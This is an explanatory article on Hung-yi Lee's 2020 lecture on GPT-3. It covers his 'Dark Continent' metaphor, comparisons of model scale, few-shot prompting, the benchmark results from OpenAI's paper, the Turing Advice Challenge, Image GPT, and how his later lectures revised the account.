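# Hung-yi Lee's lecture on GPT-3, "the model from the Dark Continent"

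## What was the lecture, and why the "Dark Continent"?

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. The American company OpenAI described it in a paper on 28 May 2020. Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅), a professor at National Taiwan University, then gave a Mandarin lecture on it for his 2020 course Deep Learning for Human Language Processing. He introduced GPT-3 as a model from the "Dark Continent", a place in the Japanese manga *Hunter × Hunter*. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made such models famous, in November 2022, so the lecture dates from a time when the general public had little reason to want an explanation of them.

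### The lecturer and his audience

Lee teaches machine learning, in which programs learn rules from data. The university's description of one of his courses, *Machine Learning and Having It Deep and Structured*, uses face detection as its example for beginners. People label many photographs according to whether they contain a face, and the machine uses them to build a model for finding faces in new pictures.

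Lee was putting recordings online years before GPT-3. The page for *Machine Learning and having it deep and structured 2015 Spring* (2015) links to videos of classes from September 2015 onward. In *Machine Learning 2020*, the opening slides of his general course, Lee (2020) told students that they could learn everything at home and should watch the videos before starting each assignment. He used class time for the latest research, which was not directly related to the homework.

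This arrangement suited people who had never enrolled. On Bilibili, a mainland Chinese video site, a repost titled *机器学习-李宏毅(2019) Machine Learning* (2018) had about 177,000 views, with a description calling it a model introductory course in Chinese. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's library lists the *NTU Speech Lab* playlist, which includes the human language course, among its open teaching resources. In Germany, Möller credits Lee's slides as a basis for some of his own in *Intelligent Agents*, a lecture at the University of Lübeck. This shows that Lee was speaking to a large Chinese-language audience beyond his classroom, many of them beginners, though none of it measures the audience for the GPT-3 lecture itself.

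### The course, the date and the surviving record

Deep Learning for Human Language Processing covered both speech and text. Its topics included speech recognition, speech synthesis, voice conversion (making one speaker sound like another) and BERT, the Google language model that dominated research on text before GPT-3.

The exact date of the recording is uncertain. Lee cannot have given the lecture before OpenAI's paper of 28 May 2020, and he filed the slides, "GPT3 (v6)", with the 2020 course. *Self-Supervised Learning*, the slides for his 2021 machine learning class, cite a paper from March 2021 and link to the video under "To learn more", at the end of a short part on GPT. The course year, 2020, is the safest date to give.

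The link on that slide has no title, but it almost certainly leads to the Dark Continent lecture. The 2021 slides recommend three further videos on language models: two on BERT, labelled parts 1 and 2, and the unlabelled one after GPT. The course page for *Machine Learning 2022 Spring* (2022) lists the same set as extra material, under the titles "BERT (part 1)", "BERT (part 2)" and "GPT-3". If the third video is the Dark Continent lecture, the 2021 class received it as optional viewing after a brief treatment of GPT in the main lecture, and the 2022 class could still find it on the page for the session of 1 April, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

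By then this was how Lee's courses normally worked. In *機器學習課程速覽* ("A quick tour of the machine learning course"), an overview from the pandemic years, Lee told students that all fifteen lectures were already online and that class time would go to new material. The old recordings stayed in use as reference material.

Three kinds of evidence for the lecture survive: the video, the text of the slides, and notes that viewers posted. The slide text records the words Lee put on screen, but many of his slides contain only a picture, and for those the text preserves at most a heading. For instance, the text of one GPT-3 slide in the 2021 set is just "Average of 42 tasks", without the graph. Viewers' notes can supply what Lee said aloud, but they paraphrase him and leave things out. The account is solid where slides and notes agree. Remarks that appear only in the notes are reports of what Lee said,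 and his exact wording is uncertain.

### What a newcomer needed to know

Lee's everyday term for what a language model does is 文字接龍, a word-chain game in which each player adds the next piece. His later slides on ChatGPT, *Chat-GPT 背後的關鍵技術* ("The key technology behind ChatGPT"), illustrate it with the question of which mountain is Taiwan's highest. The model first produces one character, 玉, which is added to the end of the question. From this longer text, the model then produces 山, completing the right answer, 玉山 (Yushan). It produces longer replies the same way, one piece at a time.

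Training consists of playing the game on text that already exists. Lee used the four characters 台灣大學, the everyday name of his own university. From a start marker the model must predict 台, from 台 it must predict 灣, and so on to the end. At each step it gives a probability to every character it knows, and training changes the model so that the true next character becomes more probable. In symbols, for a text w₁, w₂, …, training makes this sum as small as possible:

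L = − Σ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

The quantity is called cross-entropy. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right character a probability of 0.7 would add about 0.36 to the sum at that step, while a probability of 0.1 would add about 2.3.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of the model's size. The version of BERT that Lee used for comparison had 340 million parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

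Nobody has to label the text for this kind of training, because the answers are already in it. That is why the training can use so much text and why it comes first, in a stage researchers call pre-training. BERT learned from more than three billion words, which Lee compared to reading the Harry Potter series 3,000 times. BERT fills in gaps rather than continuing a text. If the second character of 台灣大學 is covered, BERT has to work out from the characters on both sides that 灣 is missing.

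A model that fills gaps is of little direct use, so engineers then fine-tune it for a particular task. They add a small untrained layer on top of the pre-trained model and train the whole on labelled examples of that task, such as sentences marked as positive or negative. This changes the parameters again and produces a model specialised for that task. Each additional task requires another round of fine-tuning and produces a separate model.

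Lee showed his students a result from his own group to illustrate how much the first stage, pre-training, could help. On a Chinese reading test, a model called QANet scored 78.1 without pre-training on F1, a measure of how far its answers overlap with the correct ones. BERT, pre-trained on Chinese and fine-tuned on the same kind of questions, scored 89.1, and people scored 93.3. The two models also differ in design, so pre-training may not account for the whole gap. Still, a student in 2020 had good reason to think of pre-training followed by fine-tuning as the normal approach.

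GPT-3 departed from the practice of fine-tuning a model for each task. Its user describes a task in the input, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model continues the text with its parameters unchanged. This is called in-context learning, and it was a large part of what Lee had to explain.

### A place outside the map

*Hunter × Hunter*, by Yoshihiro Togashi, has run in Japan since 1998. Late in the story its readers learn that the world on the characters' maps, with all its countries, sits in the middle of an enormous lake, and that a far larger land surrounds the lake. This is the Dark Continent. It holds treasures that no one in the known world can match. It also kills most of the people who go there, and past expeditions have come home with calamities instead of treasure. The major powers forbid the journey. (English has an older use of the phrase, as a Victorian name for Africa,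 which has nothing to do with Lee's.)

Lee was already using the term "Dark Continent" in his teaching before he applied it to GPT-3. He opened his 2020 machine learning course by sorting the kinds of output a machine can learn to produce. In regression, the output is a number, such as tomorrow's level of fine-particle pollution. In classification, it is a choice from a fixed list, such as whether a photograph shows bread, egg or soup. In generation, it is something complex and structured, such as a sentence or a picture. Lee added on the slide that this is called 創造 (creation) if one speaks of the machine as a person.

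The phrase "Dark Continent" appears in a viewer's notes on the lecture, though not in the text of those slides. The viewer blogs as 软耳朵DONG, and the notes, *李宏毅 Machine Learning 2020 Spring*, follow the lecture point by point. According to them, Lee remarked that many textbooks divide machine learning into only regression and classification. He compared someone who knows only those two to someone who thinks the world consists of five continents, when there is also a Dark Continent outside them. In machine learning, that continent is generation. The notes do not mention *Hunter × Hunter*, but the manga's world has a dark continent beyond the known ones, and Lee names the manga as his source in the GPT-3 lecture.

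### Wonder or warning?

Going by the manga, a model from the Dark Continent could be either a marvel from an unmapped region or one of the things that explorers should have left there.

Lee's use of the image in 2020 favours the first reading. In his notes, the comparison illustrates ignorance, because the beginner's map is too small, and doesn't involve danger. He probably didn't want his students to fear the territory either, since he gave them homework in it. As Lee laid them out, two of that course's fifteen assignments belonged to generation, one on translation and one on drawing anime characters.

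The same notes offer more direct evidence, because Lee mentioned a frightening machine in that lecture and played down the danger. While introducing lifelong learning, in which a model learns one task after another, he brought up Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He told students that the assignment might not teach them how a machine becomes Skynet, but it would teach them why a machine cannot.

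His other borrowings are just as light. He used Pokémon for an exercise in prediction, the games *Age of Empires* and *Minecraft* to demonstrate how training works, and the heroine of the anime series *Haruhi Suzumiya* as an example of a picture that an animal classifier can't handle. In the 2021 slides, Lee paired BERT with Bertolt Hoover, the character in the manga *Attack on Titan* who turns into a giant and breaks down a city's wall. That joke rests on the similar names and on size, and doesn't suggest that BERT is dangerous. Because Lee makes references like these, his use of a sinister place name is weak evidence that he meant something sinister by it.

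GPT-3 also fits the map Lee had drawn. His 2021 slides teach four ways of using BERT, in which the output is a label for a sentence, a label for each word, a label for a pair of sentences, or two numbers marking where an answer starts and stops in a document. All four are choices among given options, which puts them on the known continents. Lee writes of the GPT models, "They can do generation." On this reading, the title is close to a plain description of GPT-3 as a model from outside the known continents.

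That explanation is incomplete, because translation systems and picture generators already worked in the same territory and Lee did not give them this title. The metaphor had also changed. In the introductory course, the Dark Continent was a kind of task for students to explore, but in the GPT-3 lecture it was where the model came from. GPT-3's size probably explains the change, since it had about 500 times as many parameters as BERT and Lee liked to pair big models with big monsters. The manga's calamities also come out of the Dark Continent, so a listener who knew the story could have found the title menacing, but nothing in Lee's earlier use of the image suggests he meant it that way. The evidence suggests he meant to convey wonder at unexplored territory and at the scale of what had come out of it. He returned to the metaphor in 2024.

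## How did Lee explain GPT-3's size and its learning from examples?

Lee's 2020 slides start with a series of language models, each larger than the one before, from ELMo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in early 2018, to GPT-3. To help students grasp the difference in size, he compared the models to lengths. If ELMo were a 30 cm ruler, GPT-3 would be taller than Taipei 101, the 508 m skyscraper a few kilometres from the university.

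The comparison is about right. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and ELMo has 94 million, so GPT-3 is about 1,860 times larger, and 1,860 rulers laid end to end reach about 560 m. The other models' sizes can be converted to lengths on the same scale.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Length if ELMo is 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | Allen Institute for AI | 94 million | 30 cm |
| BERT | Google | 340 million | 1.1 m |
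| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | 5 m |
| Megatron | Nvidia | 8 billion | 26 m |
| T5 | Google | 11 billion | 35 m |
| Turing NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | 54 m |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 560 m |

Microsoft announced Turing NLG in February 2020, and three months later OpenAI described GPT-3, which is ten times as large.

Lee's list of model sizes closely follows one in OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which starts with the first GPT instead of ELMo. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) noted there that each increase in size had brought better results, and that a model's error in predicting text fell smoothly as models grew. They used GPT-3 to test whether a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt would grow in the same way, so a lecture about learning from examples could sensibly start with a list of sizes.

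Lee's 2021 slides add a larger model, Google's Switch Transformer, with 1.6 trillion parameters. On the ruler scale it would be about 5 km long, more than the height of Yushan. The comparison is looser here, because Switch Transformer uses only a small part of its parameters for any one piece of text, while GPT-3 uses all of them.

### What a parameter count tells a student

A model's parameter count is a fair guide to how much memory and computing power it needs. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 GB, far more than any single graphics processor could hold in 2020. The count is most useful as a guide to ability when the models being compared are otherwise alike. OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They had nearly the same design and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so size is the likely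 reason when the larger versions score higher.

Lee's ladder shows only the number of parameters, but the models on it differ in other ways too. ELMo has an older kind of network, BERT fills in missing words, and T5 turns one text into another. The amount of training text also grew. In *Chat-GPT 背後的關鍵技術*, Lee later gave the figures as 40 GB for GPT-2 and 570 GB for GPT-3. GPT-3 therefore had about 14 times as much training text as GPT-2, as well as more than 100 times as many parameters.

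The parameter count also doesn't measure how much computing went into training. Brown and colleagues estimate that the GPT-3 version with 2.7 billion parameters took about as much computation to train as RoBERTa-Large, a retrained BERT with 355 million. A larger model doesn't always perform better, either. With examples in its prompt, the same 2.7-billion version beat Turing NLG, which is six times larger, at guessing the last word of a passage. Part of the advantage came from the examples, which made clear that the answer should be a single word.

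### The ambition of the GPT series

Lee then turned from GPT-3's size to how people use it, again comparing it with BERT. BERT needs a separate fine-tuned copy for each task, so a team that wanted to do all nine tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, would need nine models. Nine copies of a model the size of GPT-3 would take up about 3 TB.

Each copy also needs its own labelled data. *Prompt-Based Learning* (2024), a lecture from another National Taiwan University course, lists about 390,000 labelled examples for one GLUE task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 2,500 for a smaller version of it. Someone with a new task may have none.

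Lee called the alternative "GPT 系列的野望", the ambition of the GPT series, which was to do every language task with one model through in-context learning instead of fine-tuning. The word 野望 comes from Japanese and suggests a grand, slightly reckless ambition. Taiwanese gamers know it from the title of *Nobunaga's Ambition*, a strategy game about a warlord who sets out to unify Japan. The reference fits Lee's taste, though he may not have had the game in mind.

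It makes sense to credit the ambition to the series, because OpenAI took three models to achieve it. The first GPT, in 2018, still relied on fine-tuning. In 2019 OpenAI tried giving GPT-2 its tasks through the prompt alone, but the results were poor, and it got only 4% of one set of factual questions right. OpenAI then tried the same approach with GPT-3, a much larger model. Mohit Iyyer (2020), who taught the paper at the University of Massachusetts that autumn, put the idea more bluntly in *GPT-3 and the future of language modeling*, telling students that the new approach meant "simply getting rid of fine-tuning".

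Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid fine-tuning for three reasons. Labelled data is expensive, and every new task needs more. A large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can also pick up accidental patterns in that data, so that its test score overstates its real ability. And people can usually do a new language task after a sentence of instruction or a couple of examples, rather than thousands. They left fine-tuning GPT-3 for later work because they wanted to find out how far a single general model could go.

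### The exam paper

Lee compared the new approach to an exam, where a section starts with a description of the question type (題型說明) and a few examples (少數範例) before the candidate answers. GPT-3's prompt has the same parts in the same order.

*Prompt-Based Learning*, which credits Lee for some of its slides, reproduces an exam page as text under the same two labels. The exam section has fifteen questions on vocabulary and grammar, and the instructions are to choose the best of four options for each blank. The example is "It's eight o'clock now. Sue ____ in her bedroom." The options are "study", "studies", "studied" and "is studying", and the given answer is D. Lee's 2020 slide probably showed this page as a picture, given the matching labels and the credit.

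The analogy explains how so little text can be enough. A candidate has already spent years learning English, so they need the page, with its example about Sue, only to see which part of their knowledge to use and what an answer should look like. For GPT-3, pre-training takes the place of those years of study.

It is less accurate about how the answer comes out. A candidate picks a letter, but a language model only gives probabilities to possible continuations. For multiple-choice tasks, OpenAI's researchers therefore measured how probable the model found each option and took the highest score. For an option c made of n tokens, the usual score was

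score(c) = (1/n) Σ log p(cᵢ | prompt, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

Dividing by n keeps a long answer from scoring lower just because it is long. Suppose the model gives "studies" a probability of 0.35, and for the correct answer gives "is" 0.5 and then "studying" 0.6. The correct answer's total probability is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so "studies" would win on total probability. But the correct answer wins on average log probability per token, with −0.60 against −1.05.

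### Few-shot, one-shot and zero-shot

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with three kinds of prompt, which differ in how many worked examples they include, and Lee taught the same three. The paper illustrates them with English-to-French translation, and a small version of that task shows the difference.

A zero-shot prompt has a description of the task and no examples:

```
Translate English to French.
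cheese →
```

A one-shot prompt adds a single example:

```
Translate English to French.
bread → pain
cheese →
```

A few-shot prompt has several:

```
Translate English to French.
bread → pain
milk → lait
apple → pomme
cheese →
```

In each case the model should continue with "fromage". OpenAI's few-shot prompts typically held between 10 and 100 examples. The model's context window, the 2,048 tokens it could take in at once, limited the number. The exam page gives one example, the sentence about Sue, so by this standard it is a one-shot prompt.

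Zero-shot is the most convenient setting and usually the hardest, sometimes unfairly so. Even a person asked for a table of world records for the 200 metres may not know which columns to include until they see an example. One-shot is close to how people often give each other tasks. Few-shot gives the model the most information, but the examples take up room in the prompt, and the user has to supply them again every time.

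Beside the three terms, Lee's 2021 slides add "no gradient descent". Gradient descent is the procedure that sets a model's parameters during training. The training program measures the model's error L on some examples, works out for each parameter which direction would reduce the error, and moves all of them a small step that way:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters and η for the size of the step. Fine-tuning a model on pairs such as "bread → pain" repeats this step many times, which changes θ. In a prompt, the same pair is just part of the text that the model continues. Adding it changes the probability the model computes from p(fromage | cheese →) to p(fromage | bread → pain, cheese →), but θ stays the same. The examples have no effect once the user deletes them, and the next user starts with the same model. OpenAI's researchers left open whether the model learns the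 task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

"Zero-shot" can mislead because other researchers use it for methods that involve training. Lee's 2021 slides use it in both senses. Earlier in the same set, "zero-shot reading comprehension" refers to a BERT pre-trained on 104 languages. His group fine-tuned it on English questions by gradient descent, then tested it on Chinese ones without having shown it any Chinese examples of the task. It scored 78.8 on F1, against 88.7 when they fine-tuned it on Chinese.

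### The average of 42 tasks

Lee then showed a graph from OpenAI's paper of average accuracy, meaning the share of correct answers, for eight model sizes. The averages cover all 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy and are shown separately for zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts. Zero-shot accuracy rises steadily with size, and few-shot accuracy rises faster, so examples help large models more than small ones.

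A smaller average from the same paper puts numbers on this pattern. SuperGLUE is a harder successor to GLUE with eight tasks, and these are GPT-3's average scores on it at three sizes:

| Prompt | 125 million | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 40.6 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
| One-shot | 54.4 | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| Few-shot | 50.2 | 66.9 | 73.2 |

The smallest model did worse with few-shot prompts than with one-shot prompts. The largest did better by more than four points, and the lead of few-shot over zero-shot had grown from about 10 points to 15. However, the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0, so GPT-3 was still some way behind on these tasks. The last 6.3 points of few-shot improvement also took 13 times as many parameters.

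The average over the 42 tasks can rise smoothly even when scores on individual tasks change by very different amounts. For example, between the models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, few-shot accuracy on adding two-digit numbers rose from 55.5% to 100%. On the first round of ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 36.8%, and guessing among the three possible answers would get about 33%. The average of the two rises from 44.4% to 68.4%, which looks like broad improvement, but more than nine-tenths of the gain comes from addition. Scores from guessing also differ between tasks, because a guesser gets half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost none of the sums.

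Brown and colleagues warned against treating the graph as a "rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". The heading on Lee's slide doesn't include this warning, though he may have given it aloud.

Readers disagreed about what the graph implied for larger models. In *gpt 3 a disappointing paper* and the discussion below it, the blogger Nostalgebraist argued that few-shot accuracy had nearly stopped rising on many tasks, well below the accuracy of fine-tuned models, and that averaging the tasks obscured this. A critic in the discussion replied that accuracy on several tasks had stayed flat across the smaller models and then jumped, so other flat results might also improve with size. Nostalgebraist thought most of those jumps were noise.

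The scores partly support each of them. On CommitmentBank, one of the tasks the critic named, few-shot accuracy fell from 69.6% at 1.3 billion parameters to 60.7% at 6.7 billion, then reached 82.1% at full size. That test has only 56 questions, so each is worth almost two points, and swings like these are weak evidence. The jump in addition accuracy is much harder to dismiss, because OpenAI tested it on 2,000 sums. At least one ability did appear late and quickly, and Lee's students could not have predicted from the smooth average which task would be next.

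## What did the lecture say GPT-3 could and could not do?

After explaining how GPT-3 performs a task, Lee turned to how well it does so. The text of his slides lists three topics for this half: closed-book question answering, the Turing Advice Challenge and Image GPT. About a dozen slides between them contain only pictures, which the text doesn't identify. The scores below therefore come from the research behind these topics, and Lee may have shown only some of them.

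### An exam without the textbook

Closed-book question answering tests what information a model has stored in its parameters, because the model gets only the question. An open-book system first searches a collection of documents for a relevant passage, then answers with that passage in its input.

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 three sets of factual questions and compared it with systems that other researchers had fine-tuned on such questions. Two were versions of Google's T5, one of them with extra pre-training designed for question answering. The third, RAG, was an open-book system that could search 21 million documents. These are the percentages of correct answers:

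| System | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 50.1 | 37.4 | 34.5 |
| T5 with extra pre-training, fine-tuned | 60.5 | 44.7 | 36.6 |
| RAG, fine-tuned, open-book | 68.0 | 45.5 | 44.5 |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 64.3 | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3, one-shot | 68.0 | 25.3 | 23.0 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 71.2 | 41.5 | 29.9 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat both versions of T5 with no examples, and with several examples it also beat RAG. This was strong support for the goal of doing without fine-tuning. On the other two datasets, few-shot GPT-3 scored below the better T5, although its 29.9% on Natural Questions was far above GPT-2's 4%.

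GPT-3's score on WebQuestions rose from 14.4% to 41.5%, which fits Lee's exam analogy. The examples in a prompt don't contain the answer to the next question, so GPT-3 must already have stored many of the answers. A low zero-shot score is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

A test is fair only if its questions were not in the model's training text, and much of GPT-3's training text came from the web, where test questions also circulate. OpenAI's researchers tried to remove the overlap before training, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. So they rescored each test without the items that seemed to overlap with the training text, usually because they shared 13 consecutive words with it. Most scores barely changed. On PIQA, a test of everyday physics, the check flagged 29% of the items, and accuracy was three points lower without them.

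### Sums, scrambled words and word meanings

OpenAI's paper also contains sharper contrasts between strong and weak results, though none of the following appears in the text of Lee's slides.

GPT-3 became less accurate at addition as the numbers got longer. With examples in its prompt, it got all two-digit additions right, but only 80.2% of three-digit ones, 25.5% of four-digit ones and about 10% of five-digit ones. It was not simply reciting sums from its training text, since the researchers searched that text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. Many of its wrong answers also came from failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculating.

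Whatever method GPT-3 used did not extend well to longer numbers. If its chance of getting each digit right were the same for numbers of any length, its score of 80.2% on three digits would imply about 93% per digit and about 69% on five digits, roughly seven times its real score. These results are from 2020, and by 2026 the leading models were solving research problems in mathematics.

Results varied even more on word puzzles. Few-shot GPT-3 recovered a word 67.2% of the time when the researchers put a stray symbol between its letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", but 0.44% of the time when they spelled it backwards. Working with single letters is hard for the model because most of its tokens cover a large part of a word.

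The stray-symbol puzzle helps test whether GPT-3 learns from its prompt or only recognises tasks from its training text. GPT-3 scored 8.3% with no examples, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with many. Such puzzles are rare on the web, so Brown and colleagues took the improvement as a sign that GPT-3 was learning from the prompt, though they could not rule out that the training text contained similar material.

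GPT-3 did badly at comparing two sentences. In a test called WiC, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in both. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "She sat on the bank of the river" and "She took the cheque to the bank". Few-shot GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, and rewording the prompt did not help much. A fine-tuned BERT, though far smaller, scored 69.6%.

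This may be because GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so unlike BERT, it can't use the second sentence when processing the first. Brown and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not test it. Fine-tuning may also account for some of BERT's lead.

### Advice for strangers

*Evaluating Machines by their Real-World Language Use* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) proposed the Turing Advice Challenge, which judges a model by whether its advice would help a person with a real problem, rather than against an answer key. The problems came from Reddit, an American discussion site where people ask strangers about love, work, the law and broken computers, and readers vote for the best reply.

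Each round of the test used 200 popular posts from the previous two weeks, too recent to be in any model's training data. The model wrote one reply to each post. Three paid workers saw the post with two replies, the model's and the one with the most votes on Reddit, without knowing which was which. Each worker chose the more helpful reply, and the majority choice won. A model as good as the top human advisers would win half of these comparisons.

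The best model, the 11-billion-parameter T5, won 9%. It had trained on about 600,000 pieces of Reddit advice. A simple program that found the most similar old post and copied its top reply won 2%. The second-most-popular human reply won 40%. Even good human advice usually lost to the most popular reply, so 40% is a fairer target than 100%. The models may have looked worse than they were because Zellers and colleagues disqualified workers who tended to prefer the machine's advice. That removes careless raters, but it could also remove careful ones with an unusual opinion.

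T5's failures show what the test adds to question answering. One student with a severe fear of dead animals had to dissect one for class, and the teacher had refused to set other work. T5 replied as if the student were asking the teacher to do the project. In another case, an employer had withheld taxes from a worker's pay and then admitted that the worker had never been on the payroll. The top human reply recognised a crime and recommended the state labour board, while T5 suggested filing a tax return. Yet T5 had scored above people on GLUE and almost level with them on SuperGLUE.

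A trivia question usually has a short, known answer. To give advice, a model has to keep track of who did what in a long account, work out what the person asking needs, and write several sentences without contradicting itself. Many different replies can be equally good, so advice can't be usefully scored by its similarity to one correct answer.

Zellers and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason for distrusting tests with few possible answers. Suppose a model reduces a text to some internal features A and uses them to predict a label Y. Then

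I(A; Y) ≤ H(Y)

Here I(A; Y) is the information that the features carry about the label, and H(Y) is the information in the label. A yes-or-no label holds at most one bit, so training on such labels does little to make a model keep anything else about the text, and an accidental clue in the wording may be enough to supply that bit. This argument is strongest for models fine-tuned on a test's own labels. It is weaker for GPT-3, which had no such training, and for TriviaQA, whose answers don't come from a short list.

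These results do not include GPT-3. The round took place in February 2020, before OpenAI had described GPT-3, and covered T5 and Grover, a model from the University of Washington. Lee's slide links to the challenge's web page, where the leaderboard is still dated February 2020. If Lee discussed GPT-3's advice in the lecture, he had no score for it from the published 2020 results.

*TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) later scored GPT-3 at 4% and the best T5 at 14%. GPT-3 did worse despite being 16 times larger, which is a useful correction to a lecture that starts by listing models in order of size. The comparison was not equal, though, because the team had fine-tuned T5 on advice and could not fine-tune GPT-3.

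### Drawing by the next pixel

With Image GPT, Lee moved from text to pictures. OpenAI trained a model of the same design as GPT-2 on images instead of sentences. Its researchers shrank each picture, to 32 by 32 pixels in the smallest version, and replaced every pixel's colour with the nearest one from a palette of 512. They then laid the pixels out in raster order, which runs from left to right along the top row, then along the row below, and so on to the bottom corner. The picture becomes a line of 1,024 symbols, and the model learns to predict each symbol from those before it:

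p(picture) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x₁₀₂₄ | x₁, …, x₁₀₂₃)

This is Lee's word-chain game with colours instead of characters. Given the top half of a photograph (512 pixels), the model can fill in the bottom 512. The program picks each colour at random according to the model's probabilities, so the bottom half can be different each time.

The model receives the picture as a line of symbols, with no indication that it is a picture. In a 32-pixel-wide image, the pixel directly above the current one is 32 places back in the line, and the model has to learn from the training images that this distant symbol matters as much as a close neighbour. The computation required also grows quickly with image size. Doubling the width and height gives 4,096 pixels, twice the number of tokens that GPT-3 could take in at once.

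Image GPT is a separate model, so its pictures are not evidence of what GPT-3 could do, but they show that next-piece prediction is not limited to language. Lee was still using the example in autumn 2025, when his slides on a National Taiwan University site linked to OpenAI's Image GPT page under the question of how machines draw pictures or make sounds.

The topic also helps to date the lecture. OpenAI announced Image GPT on 17 June 2020, almost three weeks after the GPT-3 paper, so Lee probably spoke after that date, unless he added the slide later.

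### Limits and harms in OpenAI's paper

Brown and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-3's longer texts repeated themselves, lost coherence and sometimes contradicted what came earlier, much as T5's advice did. The model also had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. They doubted that predicting text could keep improving models indefinitely, because training gives every token the same weight, however important it is, and a model trained only on text has no experience of the physical world. Their proposed remedies included training on pictures as well and learning from human judgements, which Lee's later lectures discuss.

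The paper then discusses misuse, such as spam, phishing, disinformation and fraudulent student essays. In one experiment, about 80 Americans read short news articles and judged whether a person or GPT-3 had written each one. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another group, shown articles from a deliberately bad model, was right 86% of the time. OpenAI's researchers had also been monitoring online forums where people discuss fraud and disinformation. They had found few experiments with language models since 2019 and no successful use, and concluded that the threat from such groups was not immediate.

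On bias, they gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probabilities of female and male words coming next. Male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations. Their summary measure was

(1/n) Σ log [ P(female | opening) / P(male | opening) ]

where n is the number of occupations. It came to −1.11. With natural logarithms, female words were typically about a third as probable as male ones. When the opening described the person as "competent", the figure fell to −2.14, or less than an eighth as probable, while "incompetent" left it almost unchanged at −1.15.

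The researchers also found prejudice about religion and race. GPT-3 used words such as "violent" and "terrorism" more often with Islam than with other religions. In five of the seven model sizes, the words it used with "Black" had the lowest sentiment score. Sentiment scores are a crude measure, since a passage about slavery will contain unhappy words even if it isn't hostile to anyone.

None of these harms appears in the text of Lee's slides, which has no heading on misuse, bias or any other safety topic. He may still have discussed them aloud or shown the graphs of the news-article experiment or the racial comparison from OpenAI's paper, which could fit on a slide without any text. The closest the surviving text comes to the subject is a link to the Turing Advice Challenge, whose workers could mark a reply as "Dangerous" and did so about 2% of the time.

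## How did Lee's later lectures change the account?

By 2021 GPT-3 was a small topic in Lee's teaching. He gave the GPT models six slides in a lecture mostly about BERT, and Switch Transformer had replaced GPT-3 as the largest model on his list. He ended the slides with a joke that humans are imitating a machine that imitates humans, referring to a meme in which people write scripts and claim that a bot wrote them after watching 1,000 hours of television.

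Two years later, ChatGPT had changed his advice. Lee told his 2024 class about a student who asked him after a lecture in spring 2023 how to make a machine sort articles into categories. Lee first gave the standard answer, to collect labelled articles and train a classifier. When he learned that the student needed this for a startup, he told them to forget all that and just use ChatGPT. He showed the class a zero-shot prompt containing a list of six news categories, such as politics and sport, and a request to classify one article. Doing without fine-tuning had been an ambition in 2020, and by 2023 Lee was recommending it for business use.

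### Specialists and generalists

In March 2024, Lee described two roads that lead from a pre-trained model. One produces a set of specialists, each fine-tuned for a single task, as researchers did with BERT. The other produces one generalist through instruction tuning, in which developers fine-tune the model on labelled examples from many tasks phrased as instructions. Lee put Google's FLAN on the second road, along with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and a 2019 paper from his own group that predates GPT-3.

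Lee's later lectures correct the 2020 account. Developers did fine-tune the generalist models that succeeded, but they did it once for everybody, and users still only had to write a prompt.

Lee explained the contrast to beginners with a pun. He called a translation program a tool (工具) and ChatGPT a 工具人, literally "tool person", Taiwanese slang for someone others use for errands. ChatGPT can do many things, but users have to tell it what they want. It is also harder to grade, because users make all sorts of requests and one request can have many good answers.

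### Does a model learn from its examples?

OpenAI's researchers had left open whether GPT-3 learned a task from its prompt or recognised one from its training. Lee addressed this question in 2024 with four short sentences labelled positive or negative, such as "The weather is lovely today" (positive) and "My luck is terrible today" (negative). He then swapped all the labels. A model that follows the examples should now label "I feel very happy" as negative, so an answer of "positive" would show that it is not following them.

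The first study he used suggested that models do ignore them. Sewon Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested 12 models, including GPT-3, on classification and multiple-choice tasks, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, accuracy typically fell by no more than five points. Using unrelated sentences from news articles in the examples lowered accuracy more than random labels did, with several of the models losing between 3 and 16 points. The examples apparently helped by showing what kind of text and what kind of answer to expect. Lee's slide gives the conclusion that models had not really understood the examples, and marks it as the view in 2022.

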